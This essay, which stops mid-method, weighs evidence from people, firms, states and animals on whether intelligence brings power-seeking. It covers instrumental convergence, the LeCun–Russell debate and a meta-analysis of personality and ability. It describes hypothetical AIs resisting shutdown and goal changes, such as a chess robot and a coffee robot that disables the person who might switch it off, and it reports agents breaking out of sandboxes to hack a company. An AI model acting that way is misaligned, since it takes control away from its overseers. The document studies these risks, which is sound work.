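# Does intelligence bring power-seeking? The evidence from people, firms, states and animals

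## The claim, its parts and how it can be tested

Power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, through money, office, force, allies or control of resources, and power-seeking is acting to gain or keep it. Some researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expect AI systems to seek more power as they become more intelligent. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that when Hinton was asked whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize that it needs to survive. Others see no such link between intelligence and power-seeking. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that machines lack the evolved instinct behind the urge to dominate, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted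 in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". Both camps appeal to evidence from people, firms, states and animals. Whether that evidence can settle the question depends on exactly what is being claimed and on how intelligence can be measured in agents as different as a senator, an oil company and an elephant.

### Wanting, getting and expanding

The debate often runs together three links:

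- Wanting: ability makes an agent want power.
- Getting: ability lets an agent get power.
- Expanding: an agent that can expand cheaply does so.

Each of the three parts, wanting power, getting it and expanding it, can hold while the other two fail. A student is bright enough to see that a seat on the student council would let her fix the library's opening hours, so she runs for one. She loses to a better-liked classmate, then turns down a vacant place on the events committee that she could have had just by asking. Her case shows wanting alone. An engineer who can repair what nobody else can is an example of getting alone. Her company promotes her until she runs a department, though she never cared to run anything, and she keeps refusing her boss's offers of a second one. Expanding needs neither talent nor ambition. A shopkeeper of average ability is content with his shop until the tenant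 next door leaves and the landlord offers him the empty unit at a third of the usual rent, so he takes it and knocks through the wall.

The links call for different evidence. A study of test scores and income tests getting, and could find a strong relationship even if clever people cared no more about money than anyone else. The objection that the smartest people rarely try to rule concerns wanting. Expanding depends mostly on the resources it takes. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that once a self-copying space probe exists, one successful launch could in time bring in a large part of the observable universe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the agent placed little value on the extra resources. An agent without an efficient way to expand, or with rivals of similar strength, may find expansion a waste. An agent that stays put when expansion takes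 a lot of resources therefore tells us little about what it would do if expansion took fewer.

### Power as an end and as a means

An agent may want power for its own sake or for what it can do with it. Psychologists have long studied the wish for power as an end. In David McClelland's theory, which *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* summarizes, the power motive is a tendency to take pleasure in having influence over others and to dislike their influence on oneself. But people also want power for various further purposes, as *Motives relate to cooperation in social dilemmas* points out, and either kind of motive can lead someone to apply for the same top job. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the person still seeks power once the further purpose no longer requires it. A mayor who ran to get a bridge built can leave office when it opens,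 but one who enjoys being in charge will look for another reason to stay.

Questionnaires can miss much of this. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* distinguishes social power (control over other people's outcomes) from personal power (control over one's own). Someone who saves much of her income so that no employer can order her about is gaining power in the broad sense, but she might score near the bottom on any dominance scale.

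The AI argument rests mainly on power as a means. Its central idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means. A malaria researcher, a yachtsman and a hermit can all use money, and all need to stay alive to get much done. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include self-preservation, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that most such aims are forms of power, since survival, resources and information all let an agent do more.

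An agent can seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a "drive" to file one, but people with all sorts of aims do, because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of those aims. He also holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which is close to Pinker's view. They disagree about whether intelligence leads an agent to want power as a means. Bostrom thinks it does, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

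Tarsney makes the thesis more precise by calling a means convergent if a rational agent whose goals were drawn at random, with no outcome favored in advance, would more likely than not pursue it. He concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is convergent, but that the claim may predict little, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more when absolute or near-absolute power is within the agent's reach. Ordinary people almost never have that chance, which makes it harder to test the claim by studying them.

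An agent may also find power useful without being willing to give up much for it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals and that he hopes to be paid every month, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A finding that able people earn higher salaries would concern only the mild, lawful pursuit of power.

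### What counts as intelligence

Researchers measure intelligence in people with sets of mental tests, such as defining words, repeating digits backward and completing abstract patterns. In 1904, Charles Spearman discovered that people who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, even when the content is very different. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reviews the evidence since then. John Carroll reanalyzed more than 400 data sets from the 20th century and found the pattern in all of them. He also found that a shared component, called general cognitive ability or *g*, accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance. Nobody knows what causes *g*, and more than half of the variation comes from narrower skills and measurement error. But *g* is stable, and scores at age 11 correlate at .6 to .7 with scores at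 about 80.

Psychologists usually report the result as an IQ, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130. An IQ therefore shows how a person compares with other people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, argue that a relative score suits machines badly because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude.

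Firms and states do not take intelligence tests, and animals are hard to test fairly. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. It is also unclear what a good animal test should predict. People trust a children's test because it predicts school results, but Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

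Anyone comparing the intelligence of firms, states or species has to use stand-ins: profit for firms, technology for states and brain size for animals. Profit is a poor stand-in because money is already a form of power, so finding that profitable firms have more power would show almost nothing. Technology has much the same problem. Brain size avoids it but is only an indirect sign of what an animal can work out.

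In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it makes sense to rank species on a single scale of intelligence. They prefer to discuss power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They attribute human power to technology, since modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors. That similarity is good evidence that a human brain is not enough for power over the planet, but weaker evidence that the brain was unimportant, because no other species built the technology.

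Another approach is to define intelligence by what it achieves. Legg and Hutter, drawing on what ten psychologists' definitions have in common, define it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Power, defined as the ability to bring about many different outcomes, is almost the same thing, though a brilliant prisoner could achieve goals in most environments and still have little power in prison. If intelligence is defined this way, the getting link is true by definition, and no evidence about people or animals could count against it. The definition also has odd implications, such as that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, as the podcaster Patel (2026) observes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*.

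In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, one of the fullest statements of the worry about AI, Carlsmith (2021) avoids the problem by using "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating and deducing. He expressly sets aside broader notions such as "achieving objectives". Whether these narrower abilities bring power is an open question that evidence can answer.

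### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence on people comes as correlations. A correlation, *r*, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities vary together in a straight line. Multiplying a person's distance from the average in ability, in standard deviations, by *r* gives their expected distance from the average in the outcome. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average in ability, so at *r* = .2 their expected outcome is .2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average. If the outcome follows a bell curve, that is roughly the 66th percentile. Even so, ability accounts for only 4% of the variance in the outcome (the square of .2), and about a third of people with an IQ of 130 would have a below-average outcome.

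A correlation of this size can still matter. Deary and colleagues put the correlation between childhood test scores and later mortality at about .15 to .2. In that research, people who scored 15 IQ points higher in youth typically had a 20–25% lower risk of illness and death over the following decades.

Some papers report a correlation corrected for unreliable measurement, which is higher than the raw one. Unreliable measures lower the observed correlation, so researchers correct it by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are .8, an observed .2 becomes .25. The corrected figure estimates how closely the underlying quantities are related, while the raw figure describes the scores people actually got. Comparing a corrected figure from one study with a raw figure from another can mislead, because the correction alone can make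 them differ.

Confounding, in which a third factor makes two quantities move together, is harder to fix. Affluent parents may help a child do better on tests and also find the child a first job, so that part of the correlation between test scores and later position is due to the parents. Researchers can compare people whose parents had similar status, and Deary and colleagues describe the separate contribution of parental status as relatively small. Education is harder to account for. Test scores at about age 11 correlate at up to .8 with national examination results at 16, so a study that adjusts for education may also remove part of the effect of ability, while one that doesn't may attribute the effects of good schools to ability. Deary and colleagues say it is uncertain how far education is a proxy for earlier intelligence.

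Evidence about individuals and evidence about groups can also lead to different conclusions. Patel notes that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with outcomes among nations. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, set up a global empire. The comparison between nations has its own confounders, but it is a reason not to infer a group's power from the careers of its members.

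Much of the popular argument relies on extreme cases. A forum post, *Intelligence as privilege escalation*, treats it as uncontroversial that the most politically powerful people in the world are not the smartest. A weak but real link between intelligence and power would produce this pattern. Suppose power and ability both follow bell curves and correlate at .2. The most powerful 1 in 10,000 people would then have an average IQ of about 112, which roughly a fifth of the population exceeds. Even so, someone with an IQ of 130 would be nearly three times as likely as someone with an IQ of 100 to reach the top 1% in power.

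The same caution applies to wanting power. One brilliant tyrant does not show that intelligence generally increases the desire for power, and such tyrants could exist even if it had no effect on average. The average is nearly all that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a typical clever colleague, but rare cases matter more if a single agent could do irreversible harm.

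## The case that intelligence brings no wish for power

Yann LeCun and Pinker think that intelligence has no effect on the desire for power. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Patel and Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argue instead that intelligence is a weaker source of power than people assume, which could be true even if every clever machine were ambitious.

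### Intelligence supplies means, not goals

LeCun and Zador, a neuroscientist, set out this argument in their 2019 essay for Scientific American. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not provide the goal.
2. Animals want to survive and reproduce because natural selection wired those goals into their nervous systems. The impulse to dominate others grew out of them.
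3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So an AI will have no impulse to dominate unless somebody gives it one.

Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. They think people wrongly link intelligence with the urge to dominate because intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors. They suspect that the urge has more to do with testosterone.

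In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker gives much the same explanation for why people confuse intelligence with a wish for power. He writes that in the human brain, reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources", because humans evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. An engineered system has no such history, and Pinker knows of no law that intelligent agents must become megalomaniacs.

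LeCun has since changed the explanation slightly. In 2019 he and Zador blamed the survival instinct, but in February 2026 he said that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, as ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports. If the survival instinct leads to dominance, a machine that protected itself for any reason would be worrying, but if the urge comes from living in a hierarchy, such a machine might still leave people alone. LeCun also holds that orangutans lack the urge, and since they evolved too, natural selection can't be the whole explanation if he is right.

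The argument works well against the idea that intelligence makes an agent want power as an end. An agent can be good at proving theorems without wanting rank. Bostrom would agree, but he worries about agents seeking power as a means to other goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point when he replied to LeCun that a machine with almost any task has a reason to stay switched on.

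Pinker does address one version of that worry, in which an AI with the goal of making paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips. He calls such stories self-refuting because an AI clever enough to transmute elements would understand what its makers meant, and engineers clever enough to build it would not give it control of the world without testing it. His point about understanding is hard to reconcile with his own premise that goals are separate from intelligence. On that premise, an AI could understand exactly what its makers meant and still not want to do it, just as a tax lawyer can understand the purpose of a law and look for a way around it. His point about testing doesn't have this problem, but it depends on careful engineers and on tests that reveal what an AI will do later.

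Pinker also remarked in 2019 that no AI program had made a move toward taking over the lab. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, and the sandboxes (the sealed-off environments meant to contain them) were leaky and badly designed. How much this helps his case depends on the agents' instructions. If somebody told them to break into systems, the incident is weak evidence of what agents choose for themselves. If they broke in because it helped with some other job, they were gaining access as a means to an end, with no urge to dominate anyone.

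### The smartest people neither rule nor wish to

LeCun also thinks that smarter people are no more likely to want power. In an early 2024 interview with Billy Perrigo for TIME, he said that the desire to dominate is "not correlated with intelligence at all". He knows many brilliant problem-solvers, including himself, who have no wish to be anyone's boss, and he adds that the leaders in international politics are not the smartest people. Belshaw, in *AI, domination, and moral character*, quotes him as saying that if the smartest people wanted to dominate, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful.

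The examples of Einstein and the political leaders are evidence about who has power, not about who wants it. Perrigo objected that the people who end up in charge are the ones with the urge to dominate. LeCun could readily accept that, because it means that ambition, not intelligence, puts people in charge.

LeCun's acquaintances are better evidence about whether clever people want power, but they are hardly a fair sample. A computer scientist mostly meets clever people who chose research, while those who preferred to run things may have gone into business or politics. LeCun's own career also shows how someone can want power as a means to another goal. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is valued at $3.5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that ThePrint cites. He may well not enjoy giving orders, but he has a reason to seek money and staff because he needs both to build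 the kind of AI he believes in.

In the Scientific American essay, Zador and LeCun make a weaker claim, that people who seek positions of power are "rarely the smartest among us". This is almost certainly true, but it would be true even if intelligence increased ambition, because the smartest people are rare in any large group. Suppose that ability and the desire for power both follow bell curves and correlate at .2. Among the tenth of people who want power most, only about 2% would be in the top 1% for ability, though that is still twice the share in the whole population. LeCun's claim that there is no correlation is stronger, and psychologists can test it.

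In a tweet quoted by Futurism, LeCun points out that political, business and military leaders often have staff and advisers smarter than they are, and asks why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines. According to The Decoder, he wants AI to resemble a brilliant staff member with no urge to dominate. *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in March 2025 he said people and superintelligent AI would relate as boss and staff.

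In any large office, a less able person can direct more able ones. The adviser takes direction partly because she lacks ambition, but also because she draws a salary, could lose her job, and would go to prison for staging a coup. Being cleverer than her boss doesn't make her cleverer than everyone who would stop her. The comparison is reassuring only if AI systems have no ambition, which LeCun has to show separately, or if similar restraints would work on them.

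### Authority, trust and organization

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel disputes the link between intelligence and gaining power. By intelligence he means skill with abstract concepts, and the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Physicists, for example, do not run the world. He even suggests that extreme power may be more closely related to height. On this view, Donald Trump is powerful because he has authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, not because he is the world's best planner.

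Patel thinks games have misled people about how intelligence relates to power. Go and Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, are designed to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, power mostly comes from having enough authority and trust to get many people to work with you. AI systems are getting smarter through training on economically valuable tasks such as coding, which is only loosely connected to power. So an AI could become far better than people at science and technology without gaining power to match.

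LeCun cites scientists' lack of power as a sign that they don't want it, while Patel cites it as a sign that their intelligence doesn't bring it. If LeCun is right, Patel's example is weaker, because scientists who never sought power tell us little about whether they could have gained it. A better test of Patel's claim would compare people who all wanted power but differed in ability.

His contrast between individuals and whole societies makes the argument less comforting than it first appears. He attributes the contrast to spillovers. People in smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors, so much of the benefit of one person's intelligence goes to others. For AI, he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", with no single AI outthinking the world. That could still shift a great deal of power. One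 reader of the essay replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could pursue shared goals together, without the complicated social dynamics that decide who leads a group of people. If so, how nations fare may be a better guide to AI than how much clever individuals earn.

### One advantage among many

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) accepts that intelligence helps in gaining power, other things being equal. But money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness help too, and an AI might have few of them. It might be unable to own property or vote, and its owners might keep whatever it earned. The usual worry about AI depends on the assumption that an advantage in intelligence eventually outweighs all these handicaps, and Grace knows of no reason to think so.

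Her evidence is informal. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, isn't a major force in the world, and elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. She also notes that many people who become very successful through cognitive skill, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying it. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, she would expect people who used it to make decisions to be at least as successful.

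Grace also argues that most of a person's power comes from other people. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can buy drinks from overseas, because millions of people have built up and shared knowledge. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted scientist. On this view, an AI twice as smart as any human would get a bigger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, rather than technology twice as good.

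Grace's argument counts against a link between intelligence and getting power, but mainly for a single AI somewhat smarter than a person. It has much less force against a large population of AI systems that gains power over many years. Grace credits human success to shared knowledge and coordination, and she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another.

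Grace also considers power as a means to other ends, and grants that it is useful for most goals. She wants some good romance, and thinks that taking over the universe would help if it took no effort or resources. But she calls it "super duper duper expensive and hard", and so finds the plan laughable. As a made-up example, suppose that ordinary dating gives somebody a 60% chance of finding love and that ruling the world would raise it to 90%, but that a failed attempt to rule it would end in prison and no love at all. The attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above two in three, and hardly anyone has ever had odds like that.

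Grace agrees that taking over would probably be easier for an AI than for her, but asks whether it would be so much easier that it became the best way to, say, raise Amazon's market share. Her argument therefore doesn't rule out an AI expanding its power, because the same reasoning would favor expansion if it became easy enough.

Grace gives other reasons why an agent might not seek power. A person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. And not every agent with a goal looks for every possible way to achieve it. Grace imagines an AI that plans and forecasts like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but doesn't invent ways to manipulate everybody's brains. Agents that always choose whatever scores highest on one fixed measure have the strongest reason to control everything. Buyers may not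 want such agents, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

### Where the sceptics disagree

LeCun and Pinker see no reason why an AI would seek power. According to ThePrint, LeCun thinks machines will want to dominate only if people hardwire the wish into them, which "of course" they won't. Pinker similarly advises against building an all-powerful, malevolent computer. Patel, by contrast, says AI could be power-seeking, since a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. Grace is less sure than LeCun that builders can choose what an AI wants. The case for worry she outlines includes the point that nobody knows a procedure for giving a powerful AI a specific goal. But she suspects that training might come close enough, because software that learns to generate faces almost never leaves out the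 nose.

LeCun accepts that somebody might build a dangerous AI, by accident or on purpose. Perrigo asked him what would happen if a person with the urge to dominate programmed that urge into an AI. LeCun answered that smarter, good AIs would take it down, and compared them to police and armies. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans already own powerful weapons, and that he considers guns a much bigger danger than AI.

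The four also differ on how much an ambitious AI could achieve. Pinker thinks that without human cooperation it would be "an impotent brain in a vat". Grace can imagine people cooperating willingly because persuasive AI systems have convinced them that AIs are an oppressed minority. Patel's automated firms would need only customers. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun said in Seoul on October 12, 2026 that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that progress will be too gradual for a superhuman AI to appear suddenly and take over. Unlike his claim about motives, his point about today's AI gets weaker as AI improves, and he is sure superintelligence will come. Grace, who collected more objections than the other three, still called existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly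 likely.

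## The case that capable agents gather power whatever they want

More than a decade before LeCun and Zador's essay, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) described machines that would gather power without any urge to dominate. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. By "drives" he means tendencies that an advanced system will have unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

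### A chess robot and 32 paper clips

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If somebody switches it off, it will play no more games, so it tries to stop them. If somebody gives it a different goal, it will play less chess, so it protects its goal too. Space, time, energy and matter all help it play, so it acquires them without caring who gets hurt. It behaves like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

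A real robot's preferences might be too inconsistent for it to reason like this, but Omohundro expects competition and self-improvement to make them more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy. Rivals can exploit such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them. A machine able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove them before any rival noticed. Bostrom is more cautious, pointing out that an agent may gain little by fixing its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them. Still, a robot needs very little consistency to recognize that being switched off would stop it from playing chess.

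Omohundro later added on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2013), that an agent has reason to acquire resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. If others already have them, it has reason to get them through trade, manipulation, theft or even murder. An agent that cared only about chess would choose among these methods by the resources they required and the risks they carried, so where policing was effective it might trade honestly for years.

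Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to expect a machine with no social life to stop at a modest level of resources. The argument for expecting this is close to LeCun's point about prestige: people gather far more than they need to live, but much of it is to gain status, mates, friends and influence. Bostrom replies that advanced technology could turn matter and energy into something useful for almost any goal. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build defenses, or computers to plan how best to run the planet.

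He even applies this to an agent that wants just 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less confidence than the last, but the agent carries on as long as checking has no relevant downside and it has nothing better to do. The agent would soon stop if each check had even a small fixed downside for it.

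### The robot that fetches coffee

In 2019, LeCun's post about the Scientific American essay started a public argument, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. A reader, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown and try to become more powerful, because both would help it make money. Russell then described a toy mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

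Suppose the chance that the person switches the robot off is 1%. If the robot leaves the button alone, it has a 99% chance of fetching the coffee. If it presses the button, it has a 100% chance, so it presses. It would do the same for any chance of being switched off above zero. Russell stressed that the robot feels no hatred and has no built-in survival instinct, and that its only goal is to fetch the coffee.

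LeCun gave five answers:

- The robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can then turn it off.
- Builders would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards.
- They could also add new safeguards later if the machine behaved badly in a way that nobody had foreseen.
- Any machine is open to physical attack, and the attacker needn't be clever: a virus can kill a person.
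- A second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power.

His first answer works for a single cup of coffee but not for Olds's stock trader, whose job never ends. The second can be tested in the toy model by giving the robot a penalty for pressing the button. If the penalty is equal to losing a tenth of a cup of coffee, the robot presses the button only when its chance of being switched off is above 10%. A large enough penalty stops it from pressing at all.

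But the penalty covers only one way for a robot to stay switched on. Zador argued that killing people would be a poor strategy, since they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many caveats to write each one into a machine's goal.

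LeCun compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He also mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong goal. LeCun can fairly reply that the company noticed the problem and fixed it. But Facebook's software could neither understand that its goal was about to change nor resist the change, whereas the chess robot would understand this and have a reason to resist.

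LeCun also argued that subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in goals, because otherwise orangutans, which are not social, would try to dominate. Orangutans are weak evidence for this, since an ape that mostly forages alone would gain little from power even as a means to other goals. LeCun's own account of law counts against the claim too. He says that laws control people by giving them subgoals such as "don't steal", which they follow to avoid punishment, and if that is right, subgoals can be strong motives.

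LeCun did not deny that the robot in Russell's model would press the button, but he said the argument would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines but gave them moronic goals without safeguards. By the end, they were arguing about how reliable the builders are. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting machines' goals right, while Russell was not, because the remaining risk was existential.

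### Why a weak link in people does not refute the argument

Carlsmith replies that some versions of LeCun and Zador's appeal to evolution don't address the argument at all. Because the argument is based on the usefulness of power rather than on how people behave, studies that find no link between intelligence and ambition in people would not weaken it.

Carlsmith also explains why people might seem uninterested in power even if he is right. Whether someone seeks power depends on their abilities, goals and circumstances. Most people are about as capable as those around them, face laws and social pressure, and have moral objections to many ways of getting ahead. For most of them, it makes little sense to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check.

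The check suggests that evidence against him would have to come from people, firms or states that could gain power with few drawbacks, could use it and had no moral objection, but still left it alone. The example also makes the argument harder to refute, since its defenders can always say that gaining power had greater drawbacks than it appeared to. They need to estimate those drawbacks before seeing what the agent does.

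Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in his argument, which is that an AI could pursue the wrong goal without seeking power. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and plans cleverly to send all the electricity to one town, when its designers wanted it to serve two. The AI might never consider plans for gaining control over anything else. Training might teach it not to consider them, just as most people go about their lives without considering murder. He suspects that this would be hard to achieve, because the AI would understand how power could help it and would have to keep ignoring that option.

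### Humanity, orangutans and babies

The argument doesn't depend on the human example, but its defenders often use it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold that intelligence made humans the dominant species on Earth and that a greater intelligence would take our place. They also use the example of orangutans, but for nearly the opposite purpose to LeCun's. Most people wish orangutans well, yet people destroy their forests because they want the land. An AI could do the same to people without malice or any wish to rule them.

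The forest example is good evidence that a powerful species can ruin a weaker one without wanting to dominate it. It doesn't show that intelligence made humans powerful. Carlsmith calls a similar argument about chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, and a single uneducated human without tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many places. Comparing many species, by brain size for instance, is a better test than one remarkable case. Carlsmith's most important reservation is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can shape the AI systems they build.

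Hinton told a conference in August 2025 that smart AI systems will seek to survive and to gain more control (Rogelberg, 2025). He said he knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He therefore wants companies to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said that evolution had produced strong maternal instincts and that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying.

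LeCun would answer that politicians direct cleverer advisers every day. But the gap in intelligence between politicians and their advisers is tiny compared with the one Hinton has in mind. The baby's control is also limited, since it can get its mother out of bed at night but doesn't decide where the family lives. It gets its way because she cares about it, which supports LeCun and Pinker's view that an intelligent agent can have kind goals. Hinton worries that nobody is putting much effort into giving AI such goals.

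Hinton also gives evolution a larger role than Carlsmith does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton traces human tribalism to competition between warring bands of chimps and expects the race between AI companies to produce systems that aren't nice to us. He largely accepts LeCun's explanation of why people are aggressive, but he doesn't accept that AI will escape similar pressures. The comparison is loose, since companies compete for customers, and few customers want a product that is nasty to them. Competition could still favor systems that get results by any means if customers see only the results.

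### What each side predicts

Some philosophers doubt that the usefulness of power helps us much in predicting what an agent will do. Tarsney found that options often cannot be ranked by power, and proved that every other convergent goal also leaves some options unranked. Thorstad accepts that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal, such as collecting keys instead of opening chests, but says no known case comes close to the indifference to people that a catastrophe would require.

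The evidence on people, firms, states and animals can still help if the two sides make different predictions about it. If LeCun and Pinker are right, the pursuit of power should depend on temperament, with people who like being in charge seeking it however clever they are. If Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith are right, it should also depend on how useful power is and what must be given up to get it, even among those with no taste for it. Patel and Grace disagree with Bostrom most about what it takes to gain power, as they expect allies, money and trust to matter more.

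Many familiar facts fit both views. The Spanish conquerors Cortés and Pizarro, for example, were ambitious men who also had an unusually easy chance to expand. The table lists what each side should expect if its argument is right. Both sides predict the observations in the last column, so those don't favor either view.

| Evidence | LeCun and Pinker: power-seeking follows temperament | Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith: it also follows usefulness and cost | Both predict this, so it cannot decide |
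|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | Clever people are no more likely to seek power, even when it would help with their other goals | Clever people more often notice when power would help, and seek it when it costs little | Clever people don't enjoy being in charge any more than others do |
| Attainment | Able people gain money and office because they do better work, not because they try harder to get them | Able people also try harder to get them when the gain is worth the effort | Able people earn somewhat more on average |
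| The very rich | Heirs with little ambition stop once they are comfortable | Even these heirs add to their fortunes when it takes little effort and helps with their plans | Self-made billionaires carry on, since ambition helped make them rich |
| Firms | Spare cash leads to growth beyond what owners want only where managers enjoy running something big | It also does so where managers don't care about size but growth brings them pay or security | Firms expand when expansion is profitable |
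| States | Capable states expand only when their leaders or people want to dominate | They also expand under unambitious leaders when expansion is cheap and useful | Rich states seldom conquer when trade gets them more for less |
| Species | A clever species that doesn't compete for rank leaves others alone | If it can plan ahead, it takes what it needs from others anyway | Humans, who are both clever and competitive, dominate; elephants don't govern gnats |

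## Do more intelligent people want power more?

LeCun's claim that the desire to dominate is "not correlated with intelligence at all" is close to the truth, at least for people. Psychologists have given people both intelligence tests and personality questionnaires for about a century. In the pooled results, people with higher intelligence scores score very slightly higher on dominance but barely differ from others in ambition, narcissism and cunning.

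### How Stanek and Ones pooled the studies

The psychologists Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones published the largest collection of these results in a book, *Of Anchors & Sails*, and summarized it in a journal article, *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023). Their assistants spent five years screening more than three million search results for studies that measured both personality and ability. The collection includes 1,325 studies from more than 50 countries, although two-thirds of the correlations come from the United States.

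Many researchers had collected both kinds of score without reporting the correlation between them. Stanek and Ones asked them for the correlations or calculated them from the raw data. Journals tend to favor striking results, so a review of published papers alone might have overstated the link. Only 29% of the correlations in the collection come from journal articles.

The pooling worked in four steps:

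1. Stanek and Ones sorted every questionnaire scale and mental test into a common list of 79 traits and 97 abilities, so that differently named scales for the same trait counted together.
2. For each pair of trait and ability, they averaged the correlations from all the samples, giving larger samples more weight.
3. They corrected the average for unreliable measurement.
4. They estimated how much the true correlation varies between settings, and gave a range that should contain 80% of the true correlations.

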